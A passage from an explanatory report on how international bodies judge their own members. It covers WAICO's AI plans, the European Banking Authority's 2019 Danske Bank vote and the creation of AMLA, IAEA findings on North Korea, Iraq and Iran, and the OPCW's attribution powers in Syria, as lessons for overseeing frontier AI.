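Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* is the one report of the members at work. It describes a "first summit" in Beijing, where Iran proposed an AI ethics department. An Iranian official said some members had welcomed the idea. A second Iranian official used the meeting to attack sanctions and accuse the United States and Israel of using AI in a strike that killed 168 pupils at an Iranian school. An ethics department could serve every member, while limits on sanctions and military AI would help Iran in particular. The delegation evidently had both shared and national aims, and it is hard to say which the ethics proposal was meant to serve.

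### A voice for developing countries, or for China

China presents WAICO as a response to the needs of developing countries. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Xi Jinping calls it an answer to "the call of the Global South". The Economic Daily commentary argues that developing countries are badly under-represented in decisions about AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and said the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

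The complaint has some basis. Guey and colleagues also rated each body from 0 to 2 on how much it emphasised closing the AI gap between rich and poor countries. Of the eight bodies and agreements they group as Western or like-minded, six scored 0, while the Global Partnership and the Seoul summit scored 1. WAICO scored 2, and any sovereign state can join it without a test of shared values. China's launch also came with 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, according to Tsinghua University (2026).

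Most of the paper's authors are at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they scored WAICO on its promises, before it had done anything. UN bodies that are open to every country also scored 2, so developing countries already had somewhere to raise these concerns. According to the researchers, those countries lacked an organisation that had open membership and also put development ahead of rights and safety.

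The paper measures that balance with an index. It scores a body's emphasis on each of five themes from 0 to 1, then adds the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracts those for rights and safety. WAICO gets +2 and the Global Partnership −1. The index indicates priorities, but a high score does not prove that a body neglects safety. A body that scored 1 on every theme except rights, and 0 on rights, would also get +2. China's 2025 action plan lists "safety and controllability" among its principles.

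Other observers stress how WAICO benefits China. Tanner and colleagues see it as part of an effort to build alternative institutions for governing AI. Caixin Global connects it with Beijing's ambition to lead on technical standards. The Business Times opinion article *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* points out that no G7 or EU country signed in July, but argues that the organisation can shape how the world uses AI without formal authority. Training is a plausible way to do this, because officials who learn on Chinese models may later buy those models and write rules that favour them.

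Some WAICO members seem to be pursuing their own national interests by taking what they can from each side, rather than simply following China. Kazakhstan signed the agreement in July, a few weeks after joining Pax Silica, a supply-chain group for chips and AI that the US State Department coordinates. Brazil and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership.

The two readings are compatible. A health ministry in Tanzania may get useful training from a programme that also helps Chinese companies. The interests are more likely to conflict over safety. None of the tasks Klerk lists, such as sharing technology, coordinating national strategies and running joint research, involves testing frontier models. If the Secretariat found that a Chinese model its members used had weak safeguards, its staff would have to decide whether to publish a finding that would harm the government that created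 and hosts their organisation. They could publish it safely only if the other members were willing to protect their jobs and replace any money that China withdrew.

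## The European Banking Authority and the Danske Bank vote

WAICO's staff have not yet had to decide whether to publish a finding against a member. The staff of the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that oversees national bank supervisors, faced that decision in 2019. They concluded that the Danish and Estonian supervisors had broken EU law in their handling of Danske Bank. A board of national supervisors, including the two accused, then rejected the finding.

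Danske, Denmark's largest bank, admitted in 2018 that about €200 billion in suspicious payments had gone through its Estonian branch between 2007 and 2015, according to an agency report carried by Zee Business (2019). Some of those payments may have been legitimate, but many people considered the case Europe's largest money-laundering scandal.

The Danish and Estonian supervisors shared responsibility for Danske's Estonian branch. A branch is legally part of the bank that owns it, so the Danish supervisor was responsible for Danske as a whole, including its management and internal controls. The Estonian supervisor was responsible for checking that the branch followed Estonia's anti-money-laundering rules. So each could assume that the other was dealing with a problem, and after the scandal broke they blamed each other in public.

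Other EU countries depended on both supervisors, because money that enters through a badly supervised branch can move on to banks elsewhere. In his statement *Danske Bank*, Giegold (2019), then a German Green member of the European Parliament, said that some of Danske's suspicious payments involved Germany's Deutsche Bank, which handled transfers for Danske. Every member state therefore shared an interest in good supervision in Tallinn.

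### How the EBA judges a supervisor

The EBA does not supervise banks itself, but it can open a "breach of Union law" investigation when it suspects that a national supervisor has failed to apply EU law. EBA staff gather the evidence and write the analysis. A panel of the EBA's chair and six board members from countries not under investigation then decides whether to propose a finding. The Board of Supervisors, which consists of the heads of the national supervisory authorities, makes the final decision by simple majority. In 2019 it had 28 national votes.

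A finding is a recommendation telling the supervisor what to correct. If the supervisor does not comply, the European Commission can issue a formal opinion. A finding can also cost a country money. In March 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people harmed by a breach could rely on the EBA's recommendation when they sued the state. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, noted this ruling in *The European Banking Authority’s (EBA) refusal to grant public access* (2021). The ruling came two years after the Danske vote, but supervisors could already foresee that a formal finding would help anyone with a claim against them.

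EU law requires Board members to "act independently and objectively in the sole interest of the Union as a whole" and forbids them to take instructions from anyone. Legally, they are much closer to members serving in a personal capacity than to instructed delegates. But each also runs a national authority, whose reputation depends partly on what the Board decides.

The Board had used the procedure to find against a national authority at least once before. In July 2018, it found that Malta's financial intelligence unit had breached EU law over Pilatus, a Maltese bank. But that unit had no seat on the Board, where a different authority represented Malta, whereas the Danish and Estonian supervisors would be present when their colleagues judged them.

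### The vote of 16 April 2019

The Commission asked for an investigation of the two supervisors in September 2018, and the EBA opened one on 18 February 2019. That month, the interim chair told the Board that a call for panel members had attracted no interest, according to EBA minutes (2019). Supervisors may have been reluctant to judge colleagues, or too busy, since the panel and the Board had only two months to finish.

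The EBA did find its panel members, and the panel sent the Board a draft alleging four breaches between 2007 and 2014. Agence Europe's *Inaction of European Banking Authority in Danske Bank case under fire* lists them from a leaked copy. According to the draft, the two supervisors failed to cooperate properly, the Estonian supervisor breached the money-laundering rules, and the Danish supervisor breached both the money-laundering rules and the general rules on supervising banks.

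The Board met at the Banque de France in Paris. According to the EBA's minutes, *Board of Supervisors meeting* (2019), it gave Jesper Berg, the head of the Danish supervisor, a second term on the EBA's Management Board near the start. The reappointment shows that the Board was about to judge one of its own senior members, but it looks routine and is not a sign of a deal.

When the Danske case came up, the interim chair presented the draft, and the Danish and Estonian members replied. Both argued that the facts did not support the conclusions and that the legal analysis went beyond what was reasonable. The other members then discussed the draft and rejected it.

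The EBA's *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law under Article 17* (2019), a letter it sent to the Commission ten days later, gives the main reasons. A number of members accepted that there had been failings "with the benefit of hindsight" but did not think these breached EU law. They also questioned using the procedure for periods before the EU's fourth money-laundering directive of 2015. Many members thought the duties in the older directives were not "clear and unconditional" enough to support a finding of a breach.

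The EBA kept the individual votes secret until late October 2021. MLex's *Danske laundering probe saw Danish, Estonian supervisors vote on their own case, report shows* (2021) lists the votes by country. Grouping the countries by region makes the pattern easier to see.

| Supervisors from | For | Against | Abstained or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark and Estonia | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Sweden | 0 | 4 | 0 |
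| The other 22 member states | 1 | 7 | 14 |
| Total | 1 | 13 | 14 |

France cast the only vote for the finding. The two accused supervisors, Denmark's and Estonia's, voted against it, but it would have failed by 11 votes to 1 without them. The 14 supervisors who abstained or stayed away mattered more, because the finding would have passed by 15 votes to 13 if they had all supported it. Vixio's *Estonia And Denmark Regulators Helped Vote Down EBA’s Proposal* (2021) lists 12 abstentions, including Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom, which leaves two absences.

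All four Nordic and Baltic neighbours voted against the draft, compared with 7 of the other 22 countries. They may have known the case better than most, but they may also have had more to lose from a precedent. Swedish and Baltic supervisors were then investigating the Swedish bank Swedbank, after a broadcaster reported that up to €20 billion a year from high-risk customers had gone through its Estonian branch. The Swedish supervisor was in much the same position as the Danish one, so the draft's reasoning might have applied to it next. Four votes are too few to show which explanation is right.

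### Supervisors protecting supervisors

In the three-state example under "What national officials on international bodies are there to do", the countries not targeted by a finding gain from it and vote for it. In the Danske Bank vote, eleven countries that were not accused voted against. One reason may be that the voters ran the same kind of authority as the one accused. Several of them observed that others could face similar criticism where a bank had failed or broken the rules on a large scale. A supervisor who expects to be accused one day has a reason to keep the standard of proof high.

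This kind of interest belongs more to the national authority than to its country. Danes and Estonians might well have benefited from a finding that forced their supervisors to improve. Pervenche Berès, a French member of the European Parliament who had led its work on reforming the EBA, said that the authorities wanted to "bury the scandal and protect each other". She also said that they always put the national interest first, which is a somewhat different accusation. No published document shows a government telling its supervisor how to vote, and the Board could have reached this result without such an instruction.

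Before the vote, Berès and Giegold had both wanted a more independent EBA, and the result helped their case. There were also respectable reasons for voting against the draft.

### The defence of the two supervisors

The legal argument is the strongest part of the defence. A directive sets goals that each country writes into its own law, and the money-laundering directives set only minimum standards. A rule that a supervisor must monitor banks adequately does not settle whether one inspection in three years is enough. If the rule is that vague, a supervisor can do poor work without clearly breaking the law. The Commission, which had asked for the investigation, acknowledged part of this problem later in 2019, when it said the case raised questions about how to hold supervisors to account, "especially when working with minimum harmonisation Directives".

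Members also disputed the facts. Many thought the two supervisors had cooperated well, even though they had blamed each other in public. Some thought the draft relied too heavily on warnings about money laundering that a non-EU country had sent to both supervisors.

Those warnings weaken the objection about hindsight. It would be unfair to judge a supervisor's work in 2012 by the standards of 2019, and some members feared that the draft did so. But if both supervisors had received warnings at the time, part of the question was how they had responded to what they already knew, which can be judged without hindsight. The Estonian supervisor told MLex that it had made money laundering a strategic priority since 2014, ordered Danske to improve its controls in 2015 and later shut down the branch. Most of the period the draft covered came before these steps.

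Some members also objected that the EBA had chosen the wrong procedure. They would have preferred a peer review or a report on lessons learned, which could have criticised the supervisors without accusing them of breaking the law. This idea is sensible, particularly if supervisors are more open when nobody is judging whether they acted legally. But the minutes record no decision to start such a review of the Danske case, and the EBA's letter offered only its general programme of training and reviews. The only member to support a breach finding, now known to be France, answered that such a finding was not a criminal conviction. It would have led to recommendations for better supervision.

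The Danish supervisor, the Danish FSA (2019), said that the staff had not taken enough account of the evidence in its reply. Some panel members also complained about how far the panel was involved in assessing the two supervisors' comments, and questioned the short timetable. So at least some of the criticism of the process came from people with no direct stake in the result.

In 2021 Berg told MLex that the "massive vote" against the draft showed there had been no case. This argument is much weaker, because it assumes the Board was impartial, which is the point in dispute. In addition, half of the Board's members did not vote against the draft.

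### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors, which checks the work of EU bodies, examined the procedure in *EU efforts to fight money laundering in the banking sector are fragmented* (2021). The auditors did not name Danske, but their description of the second of two investigations matches the Danske case. They found that EBA staff had investigated comprehensively and followed the internal rules, but did not say whether the supervisors had broken the law.

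The auditors also found "written evidence of attempts to lobby panel members" while the panel was considering the draft, but they did not publish the messages or name the senders. The law already barred governments and national supervisors from trying to influence Board members, but the EBA's rules for these investigations did not cover approaches from one Board member to another. In its reply to the auditors, the EBA said it had, "when necessary", advised panel members against accepting attempts to influence them, which suggests that it knew of some attempts.

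It is unclear whether the lobbying worked. Six national supervisors sat on the panel that proposed the draft, yet only France voted for it in the full Board, so at least five of the six voted against their own panel's proposal, abstained or stayed away. They may have given in to pressure, but they may also have sent the draft forward so that the whole Board could debate it, or changed their minds after hearing the Danish and Estonian replies.

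The auditors thought that national supervisors had too much influence in the EBA. As evidence, they cited the lobbying and the EBA's handling of other money laundering cases. The Commission had sent the EBA four requests about money laundering. After the Danske vote, the EBA closed two of them without an investigation, one 13 months after the request and the other after 26 months. It said they had no substantial prospect of success given the earlier decision.

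Secrecy made the Board's conduct hard to check. In a letter to the Ombudsman, the EBA (2021) argued that publishing votes would expose members to more national pressure, especially from banks, and make it harder for them to act in the EU's interest. This argument has some merit because a supervisor who votes against a powerful domestic bank may be safer if the bank cannot prove it. But secrecy protected members more from the public than from one another, since they already knew how their colleagues argued. The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, thought confidentiality could make undue pressure more likely. The EBA then released the records as an exception, citing the auditors' evidence of lobbying.

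O'Reilly also concluded, in her 2022 *Decision on the European Banking Authority's refusal to grant public access*, that the accused supervisors should not have voted. The EBA replied that, when it was being set up, the Commission had advised it that the law did not allow it to exclude any member from a vote. The EBA's own rules did bar members with a "material" conflict of interest, but it did not apply this to conflicts that arose from a member's official job. O'Reilly found it hard to see why those conflicts should count for less.

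### A rule against voting on one's own case

The EU was already changing the EBA's rules when the Board voted. Giegold writes that most of the large groups in the European Parliament had wanted an independent executive board to decide when members of the Board of Supervisors had a conflict of interest. Governments saw this as a limit on their sovereignty and blocked it. Parliament adopted a weaker reform in April 2019, and it took effect in January 2020.

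Since then, Board members with a conflict of interest must stay out of the discussion and the vote. The EBA's policy covers members from the accused authority and from any other authority in the same country, so it would also have excluded the Maltese member in the Pilatus case. The EBA extended the rule to its panels and promised further changes after the auditors' report.

The new rule corrects an obvious unfairness, and keeping accused supervisors out of the discussion may matter more than removing their votes. But the rule would probably not have saved the Danske finding, because eleven other supervisors voted against the finding. All supervisors share an interest in not being judged too strictly, and a rule about conflicts of interest in a particular case cannot remove that.

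By 2020 the Commission had concluded that the EBA would need deeper reform before it could receive new powers over money laundering, according to MLex's *EU financial watchdogs’ secrecy subject to official probe*. The EU chose to create a separate agency.

### The Anti-Money Laundering Authority

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1620* (2024) set up the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) in Frankfurt. AMLA is to supervise selected high-risk financial firms directly and oversee the national authorities that supervise the rest. It must review those authorities regularly and investigate systematic failures. The regulation also removed the EBA's provisions on money laundering.

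AMLA has two boards, and the important change is in who decides about individual cases.

| Question | EBA in April 2019 | EBA since January 2020 | AMLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a case against a national supervisor? | Board of national supervisors | The same board, without members who have a conflict | Executive Board |
| Can the accused supervisor vote? | Yes | No | No |
| Who adopts general rules and guidance? | Board of national supervisors | Board of national supervisors | General Board of national authorities |

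AMLA's Executive Board has a chair and five other full-time members. According to AMLA, it makes decisions about individual firms and, where relevant, individual supervisors. The General Board consists of the heads of national supervisory authorities or, for some subjects, of national financial intelligence units. From 2028, the heads of the supervisory authorities may also give opinions on draft decisions about the firms that AMLA supervises directly. The AI Act has a similar division of roles, in which the AI Board advises and the Commission makes decisions about developers.

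If a case like Danske arose again, the supervisor of the country concerned could argue with AMLA's staff and lobby the Executive Board, but its fellow supervisors would no longer vote on the case. The supervisor would have to persuade a majority of six people who work on money laundering all year and have no national authority of their own to protect.

National influence remains, because governments and national authorities helped choose those six people. The General Board voted to approve the first candidates for the Executive Board, according to AML Intelligence's *APPROVED*. Committees of the European Parliament then held hearings and voted by secret ballot, and governments made the appointments in the Council of the EU. The five members have four-year terms, and some may later want senior jobs in their own countries, which would give them a reason not to offend a national authority. Parliament's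 hearings make it harder for governments to install a loyal candidate quietly, but they don't address members' later career hopes.

National authorities may also choose to participate less. AML Intelligence reports that some delegations questioned the need for monthly General Board meetings. The heads of these delegations also run large authorities at home, while the Executive Board's members have no other job. If the General Board meets rarely, the Executive Board's members and their staff will probably settle more of the detail before the General Board sees a draft.

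AMLA has so far mostly been setting itself up. Its chair, Bruna Szego, started work in February 2025, and the General Board first met that March. The Executive Board adopted its rules of procedure in June 2025, and Parliament's committees confirmed the board's fifth member, Hennie Verbeek-Kusters, in December. As of late 2026, AMLA does not appear to have issued a finding against a national supervisor, and its direct supervision of firms is due to begin in 2028. Nobody yet knows whether the Executive Board would find against an influential country's supervisor, or what governments would do if it did.

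Even a firm decision would not prove that the new board was the reason, because the EU changed the law at the same time as the institution. It moved many of the rules for banks from directives into a regulation that applies directly in every country, and it gave AMLA the task of drafting more exact standards and a common method of supervision. The objection that the rules were too vague should therefore be less persuasive in future. If AMLA finds a breach in 2029 that the EBA's Board would have rejected ten years earlier, clearer rules might explain the change as well as more independent decision-makers would. The EU is due to review the arrangement by the end of 2030, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1620* (2024). By then, AMLA will have supervised firms directly for three years at most.

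## The International Atomic Energy Agency's board and inspectors

After the Danske vote, the EU took decisions about individual supervisors away from their fellow supervisors. By contrast, at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not secretly diverting nuclear material to weapons, staff gather the facts and governments decide what they mean. Some proposals for AI would copy this arrangement (see "Proposals for an international body to oversee frontier AI"). The agency has operated since 1957, so its record is far longer than that of any AI body.

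### From a sample to the Security Council

Suppose inspectors find traces of uranium at a site that a country never declared. Under the IAEA's statute, they report any breach to the Director General, who heads the staff and must pass the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments. If the board finds a breach, it must call on the country to correct it and "shall report the non-compliance" to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The board can cut off the agency's help to the country, but only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member.

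Thirteen of the board's seats go to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, worldwide or in their region. The agency's full membership elects the other 22. Each government on the board has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions. The governors are mostly ambassadors and vote as their governments instruct.

The staff, by contrast, may not take outside instructions, and governments may not try to influence them, much as under the UN Charter. But the statute makes the Director General "subject to the control of" the board, so the 35 governments acting together can direct the staff's work.

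Most inspections take place under a safeguards agreement, in which a country declares its nuclear material and lets the agency check it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires such an agreement from members without nuclear weapons, but not from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France, the five countries with a veto in the Security Council. So the governments with the most power over a case are very unlikely to face one.

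### North Korea, 1992–93

Before 1991 the agency mostly checked the sites that countries had declared. The discovery that year of Iraq's secret weapons programme persuaded member countries that inspectors should look beyond those sites, and North Korea was the first big test of this approach.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel, in a single operation two years earlier. Inspectors took samples and dated them. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into the element americium at a rate of about 5 per cent a year. Separating plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows roughly when the separation took place. The samples indicated several operations over several years. The composition of the waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors, which suggested that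 there was more plutonium. An IAEA account of the dispute left open whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms.

The agency asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection, a procedure that lets the agency seek access beyond the places a country has declared. He showed the board American satellite photographs that suggested North Korea had tried to disguise one of the sites. The board twice backed his request and called access "essential and urgent", according to the IAEA. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the board voted 28 to 2 to find North Korea in breach, "based on the Report of the Director General", as the IAEA told its members. China and Libya voted against, and four countries abstained.

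The staff greatly affected what governments knew. American intelligence agencies already had suspicions, but other governments had little reason to take those on trust and found laboratory results much easier to accept. The staff also strongly influenced the vote, since the board adopted their conclusion almost unchanged. China's vote against it may have protected an ally, although China also argued that talks would work better than pressure.

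North Korea still did not let the inspectors in. It froze its plutonium production in 1994 under a deal with the United States, which offered fuel oil and new reactors in return. The agency's finding probably helped start the negotiations, but the American offer did more than the board's demand to bring about the freeze. Inspectors monitored the freeze until North Korea expelled them in December 2002, and the country tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

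### Iraq, 2003

In November 2002 the UN Security Council sent inspectors back to Iraq and had them report directly to it, bypassing the IAEA's board. The agency, by then led by Mohamed ElBaradei, handled the nuclear questions, while a separate UN team looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

American officials relied heavily on two pieces of nuclear evidence. The first was Iraq's attempt to buy aluminium tubes, which the officials believed were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The inspectors compared the tubes with Iraq's rocket designs and purchase records and concluded that they were probably for rockets. The second was a set of documents about a purchase of uranium from Niger. The agency asked for them in December, and the United States handed them over in February. The agency's staff soon established that they were forgeries, partly because some officials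 named in them were not in office on the dates given.

ElBaradei told the Security Council all this on 7 March 2003, and added that three months of inspections had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The American vice-president, Dick Cheney, said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began on 20 March. The Americans' own search after the invasion found that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

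Hawkins and colleagues cited the inspectors in Iraq as an example of staff who had little autonomy because of American pressure. On the nuclear questions, at least, that pressure did not change the findings, and the inspectors publicly gave governments the correct answer almost two weeks before the war.

The findings may also have affected votes. The United States and Britain wanted a second resolution to support the use of force but gave up when they could not find enough votes. ElBaradei's report gave undecided members such as Chile and Mexico a good reason to hold out. But France and Russia had already threatened to veto the resolution, so it would have failed anyway.

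Iraq opened its sites, but the inspectors deserve little of the credit because an American army was gathering on its border. Iraq was invaded despite cooperating, and other governments under suspicion could reasonably have concluded that a favourable report from the inspectors offers little protection.

### Iran's first referral, 2003–2006

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that an Iranian opposition group exposed parts of a secret nuclear programme in 2002, and that inspections afterwards found Iran in violation of its obligations. In November 2003 ElBaradei reported that Iran had hidden uranium enrichment work for 18 years, but that the agency had so far found no evidence that the work was part of a weapons programme.

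The United States wanted the board to refer Iran to the Security Council at once. Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and did not want to lose that agreement. The board criticised Iran's concealment by consensus but did not formally find a breach. Almost two years later, after Iran had restarted part of its programme, the board did find one, based largely on facts the staff had reported in 2003. Governments therefore decided when to act on the staff's findings.

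The board has voted on Iran many times since. These are its two findings of a breach, its two referrals and two resolutions in between:

| Vote | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Finds a breach | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2025 | Finds a breach | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Demands information on enriched uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
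| June 2026 | Demands information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

In 2005 only Venezuela voted against the resolution on Iran, while Russia, China, Brazil, South Africa and Pakistan were among those that abstained. Russia and China then voted in February 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council, after Iran had broken the agency's seals on its enrichment equipment and the major powers had agreed that the Council would wait a month before acting. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against, and Algeria, Belarus, Indonesia, Libya and South Africa abstained.

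India's votes fairly clearly served its national interests. It supported both resolutions while negotiating a deal with the United States that would let it buy nuclear technology. Days before the second vote, the American ambassador in Delhi said publicly that the deal would fail in Congress if India did not vote with the United States. India may also have thought that Iran was in breach, as the staff's evidence suggested, but the warning would have been unnecessary if India had already decided to vote on the evidence alone.

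The referral led the Security Council to order Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and to impose several rounds of sanctions when it refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran first responded to the referral by withdrawing from a voluntary arrangement that gave inspectors wider access, and it continued to enrich uranium. It accepted strict limits and close monitoring only in 2015, in a deal that lifted the sanctions. The United States left that deal in 2018, and Iran then gradually stopped complying with it.

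### The finding of June 2025

The next finding began in November 2024, when the governments on the board asked the Director General, now Rafael Grossi, for a "comprehensive and updated assessment" of possible undeclared nuclear material. The staff's response, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), came out on 31 May.

The staff concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The three places had been part of a structured secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had kept leftover material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018 and then moved it, but the agency did not know where. Without credible answers from Iran, the staff could not tell whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared stocks or hidden.

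On 12 June the board found Iran in breach. The resolution published by the IAEA repeats the staff report's conclusions and bases the finding on Iran's failures "as detailed in" that report. Denmark had no vote on the board that year, but it also based its position on the report, which it said reached "clear and disturbing conclusions" (Denmark's *Agenda item 6f* (2025)). The staff therefore influenced the text a great deal, but the United States, Britain, France and Germany set the agenda by drafting the resolution.

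Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the resolution, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025) lists the eleven abstentions: Algeria, Armenia, Bangladesh, Brazil, Egypt, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Thailand. Paraguay and Venezuela had no vote. Russia's envoy, Mikhail Ulyanov, said the resolution lacked "wide and convincing support", as TASS's *IAEA Board of Governors passes anti-Iranian revolution* reports. He had a point, since the 19 votes in favor came from barely more than half of the board's 35 members.

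The staff's evidence does not explain why Russia and China moved from support in 2006 to opposition in 2025, since Iran by then had much more enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The two countries' relations with the West had changed, and they believed the United States had caused the crisis by leaving the 2015 deal. Armenia borders Iran and has little to gain from offending it. Votes like these seem to reflect foreign policy much more than judgements about the evidence.

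The last three votes in the table are a better test of the staff's influence because the same 35 governments sat on the board for all of them. Support rose from 19 to 21 and then to 23, while abstentions fell from 12 to 8. During that time the staff repeatedly reported that Iran was refusing access. The reports may have persuaded a few hesitant governments, but a war with Iran had also begun in February 2026 and may have changed their votes for other reasons.

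### Fifteen months of delay, and what Iran did

Under the statute, the board "shall" report a breach, but there is no deadline. In June 2025 the board promised only to address the timing later. It then put the report off in September and November 2025 and in March 2026, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). Another resolution in June 2026 did not report the breach either. A Western diplomat told AP that it was meant to "keep diplomatic pressure on Iran" (*UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026). The sponsors seem to have treated reporting, a legal duty, as a threat they could hold in reserve.

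The board finally reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and one member could not vote because it owed money, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). This referral will probably achieve much less than the one in 2006, because Russia and China are now likely to veto any sanctions. The earlier UN sanctions had already returned in 2025, after the United States and Iran failed to agree on how to restore the 2015 deal.

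Israel began bombing Iran the day after the June 2025 finding, and the United States joined later that month. Iranian officials have said the staff report provided a pretext. Israel cannot have prepared such a large attack overnight, so the vote is unlikely to have caused it, although it may have made the attack easier to justify.

Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September 2025, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran cancelled that agreement after the board's resolution in November (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The four governments that sponsored the resolution wanted more information about Iran's uranium, but its immediate effect was to reduce what the agency's staff could collect.

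By November 2026 the agency could not say what had happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium. Iran had about 440 kilograms before the bombing, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station from 12 to 15 September but none of the bombed sites. They have never seen a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the agency that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended (JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026)). In a report that month, the staff encouraged Iran to consider "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

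### What governments can withhold

A country can reduce the quality of the agency's inspections without formally refusing them. Iran's safeguards agreement allowed it to reject individual inspectors, and in 2023 it barred several of the agency's most experienced ones while letting others continue.

Governments also decide what intelligence the staff receive. In North Korea, American photographs helped the inspectors make their case. In Iraq, they could not expose the Niger forgeries until Washington handed them over. Israel's prime minister publicly named Turquzabad as a secret nuclear site in 2018, and the inspectors' samples later confirmed that uranium had been there. The staff tested that claim themselves, as they had tested the American claims about Iraq, but they have no spies and depend on governments for many of their leads. Even if they handle every sample scrupulously, they can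 still look much harder at the enemies of countries with good intelligence than at those countries' friends.

The board also has control through the budget and the appointment of the Director General. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, so if all 35 governments vote, 12 can block an increase. The Director General needs the support of two thirds of the board and the approval of the full membership, and the term is only four years. The United States tried to prevent ElBaradei's reappointment in 2005, after he had contradicted it on Iraq and, in its view, been too soft on Iran. Too few other governments agreed, and he got a third term. A similar attempt could still make a less secure Director General more careful.

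His successor, Yukiya Amano, seems to have needed less persuading. In a 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later published, American diplomats reported that he had called himself "solidly in the U.S. court" on every key strategic decision, including the handling of Iran. The cable may exaggerate, since the diplomats had reason to send Washington good news and Amano, as the agency's new head, had reason to please its largest contributor. Even so, it is direct evidence that the rule against outside influence does not always work.

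### Is the Director General partial?

Iran makes a similar charge against Grossi. Its mission in Vienna accused the agency in September 2026 of "unprofessional, unobjective, semi-technical, and politically influenced reporting", according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The mission defends the charge in a longer note, which the Iranian news agency Mehr published. It says Grossi had not condemned the attacks on sites under the agency's safeguards, although Iran had warned him about them beforehand. It also says that his staff had revised conclusions on questions Iran considered settled, and that he made public political statements that Iran's enemies could use. The mission adds that the safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime.

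Grossi and his staff have answered parts of this. On the first day of the Israeli attack, Grossi told the board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. A few days later he said that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon, a statement that did little to help the governments doing the bombing. An Iranian spokesman replied that Grossi had said so too late. The staff accept that the attacks created an "unprecedented situation", but they say that Iran's reporting duties still apply and that the Cairo procedures took account of its concerns while keeping to the safeguards agreement (IAEA (2026)).

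Iran has some grounds to question Grossi's even-handedness over the attacks, because he criticised attacks on nuclear sites in general but was more careful about blaming the countries responsible. That criticism does not affect the evidence of uranium particles, which inspectors found years before the war and which Iran has never explained to the agency's satisfaction. The board praised the staff in June 2025 as "professional, independent and impartial", but this is weak evidence of their impartiality because Iran's opponents drafted the text.

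Argentina nominated Grossi for UN Secretary-General in November 2025, while he was still running the agency. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate. They include the United States as well as Russia and China, which were defending Iran. His career interests therefore gave him a reason not to anger any of the five, but did not clearly favour one side in the dispute.

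### Naming the attacker in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a similar structure, with a council of 41 governments and a technical staff who carry out inspections. In 2018 its members gave the staff the power to name those responsible for a chemical attack, which the IAEA's inspectors lack in this form.

Until mid-2018, the OPCW's own missions in Syria could establish whether a chemical weapon had been used, but not who had used it. A joint team with the UN did name perpetrators, including the Syrian government, until Russia vetoed its renewal in late 2017. Britain and other governments then took the question to a special meeting of all OPCW members, where no country has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let the staff identify perpetrators, exceeding the required two thirds of votes cast, or 71. Russia, China, Iran and Syria were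 among those voting against.

In its first report, in April 2020, the new investigation team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Syria would not let the team in, so the investigators relied on witnesses, samples, munition fragments and satellite images. They later held the air force responsible for chlorine attacks on Saraqib and Douma in 2018. They also blamed Islamic State, an enemy of the Syrian government, for a mustard gas attack on Marea in 2015, which makes it harder to argue that they were simply working against Damascus.

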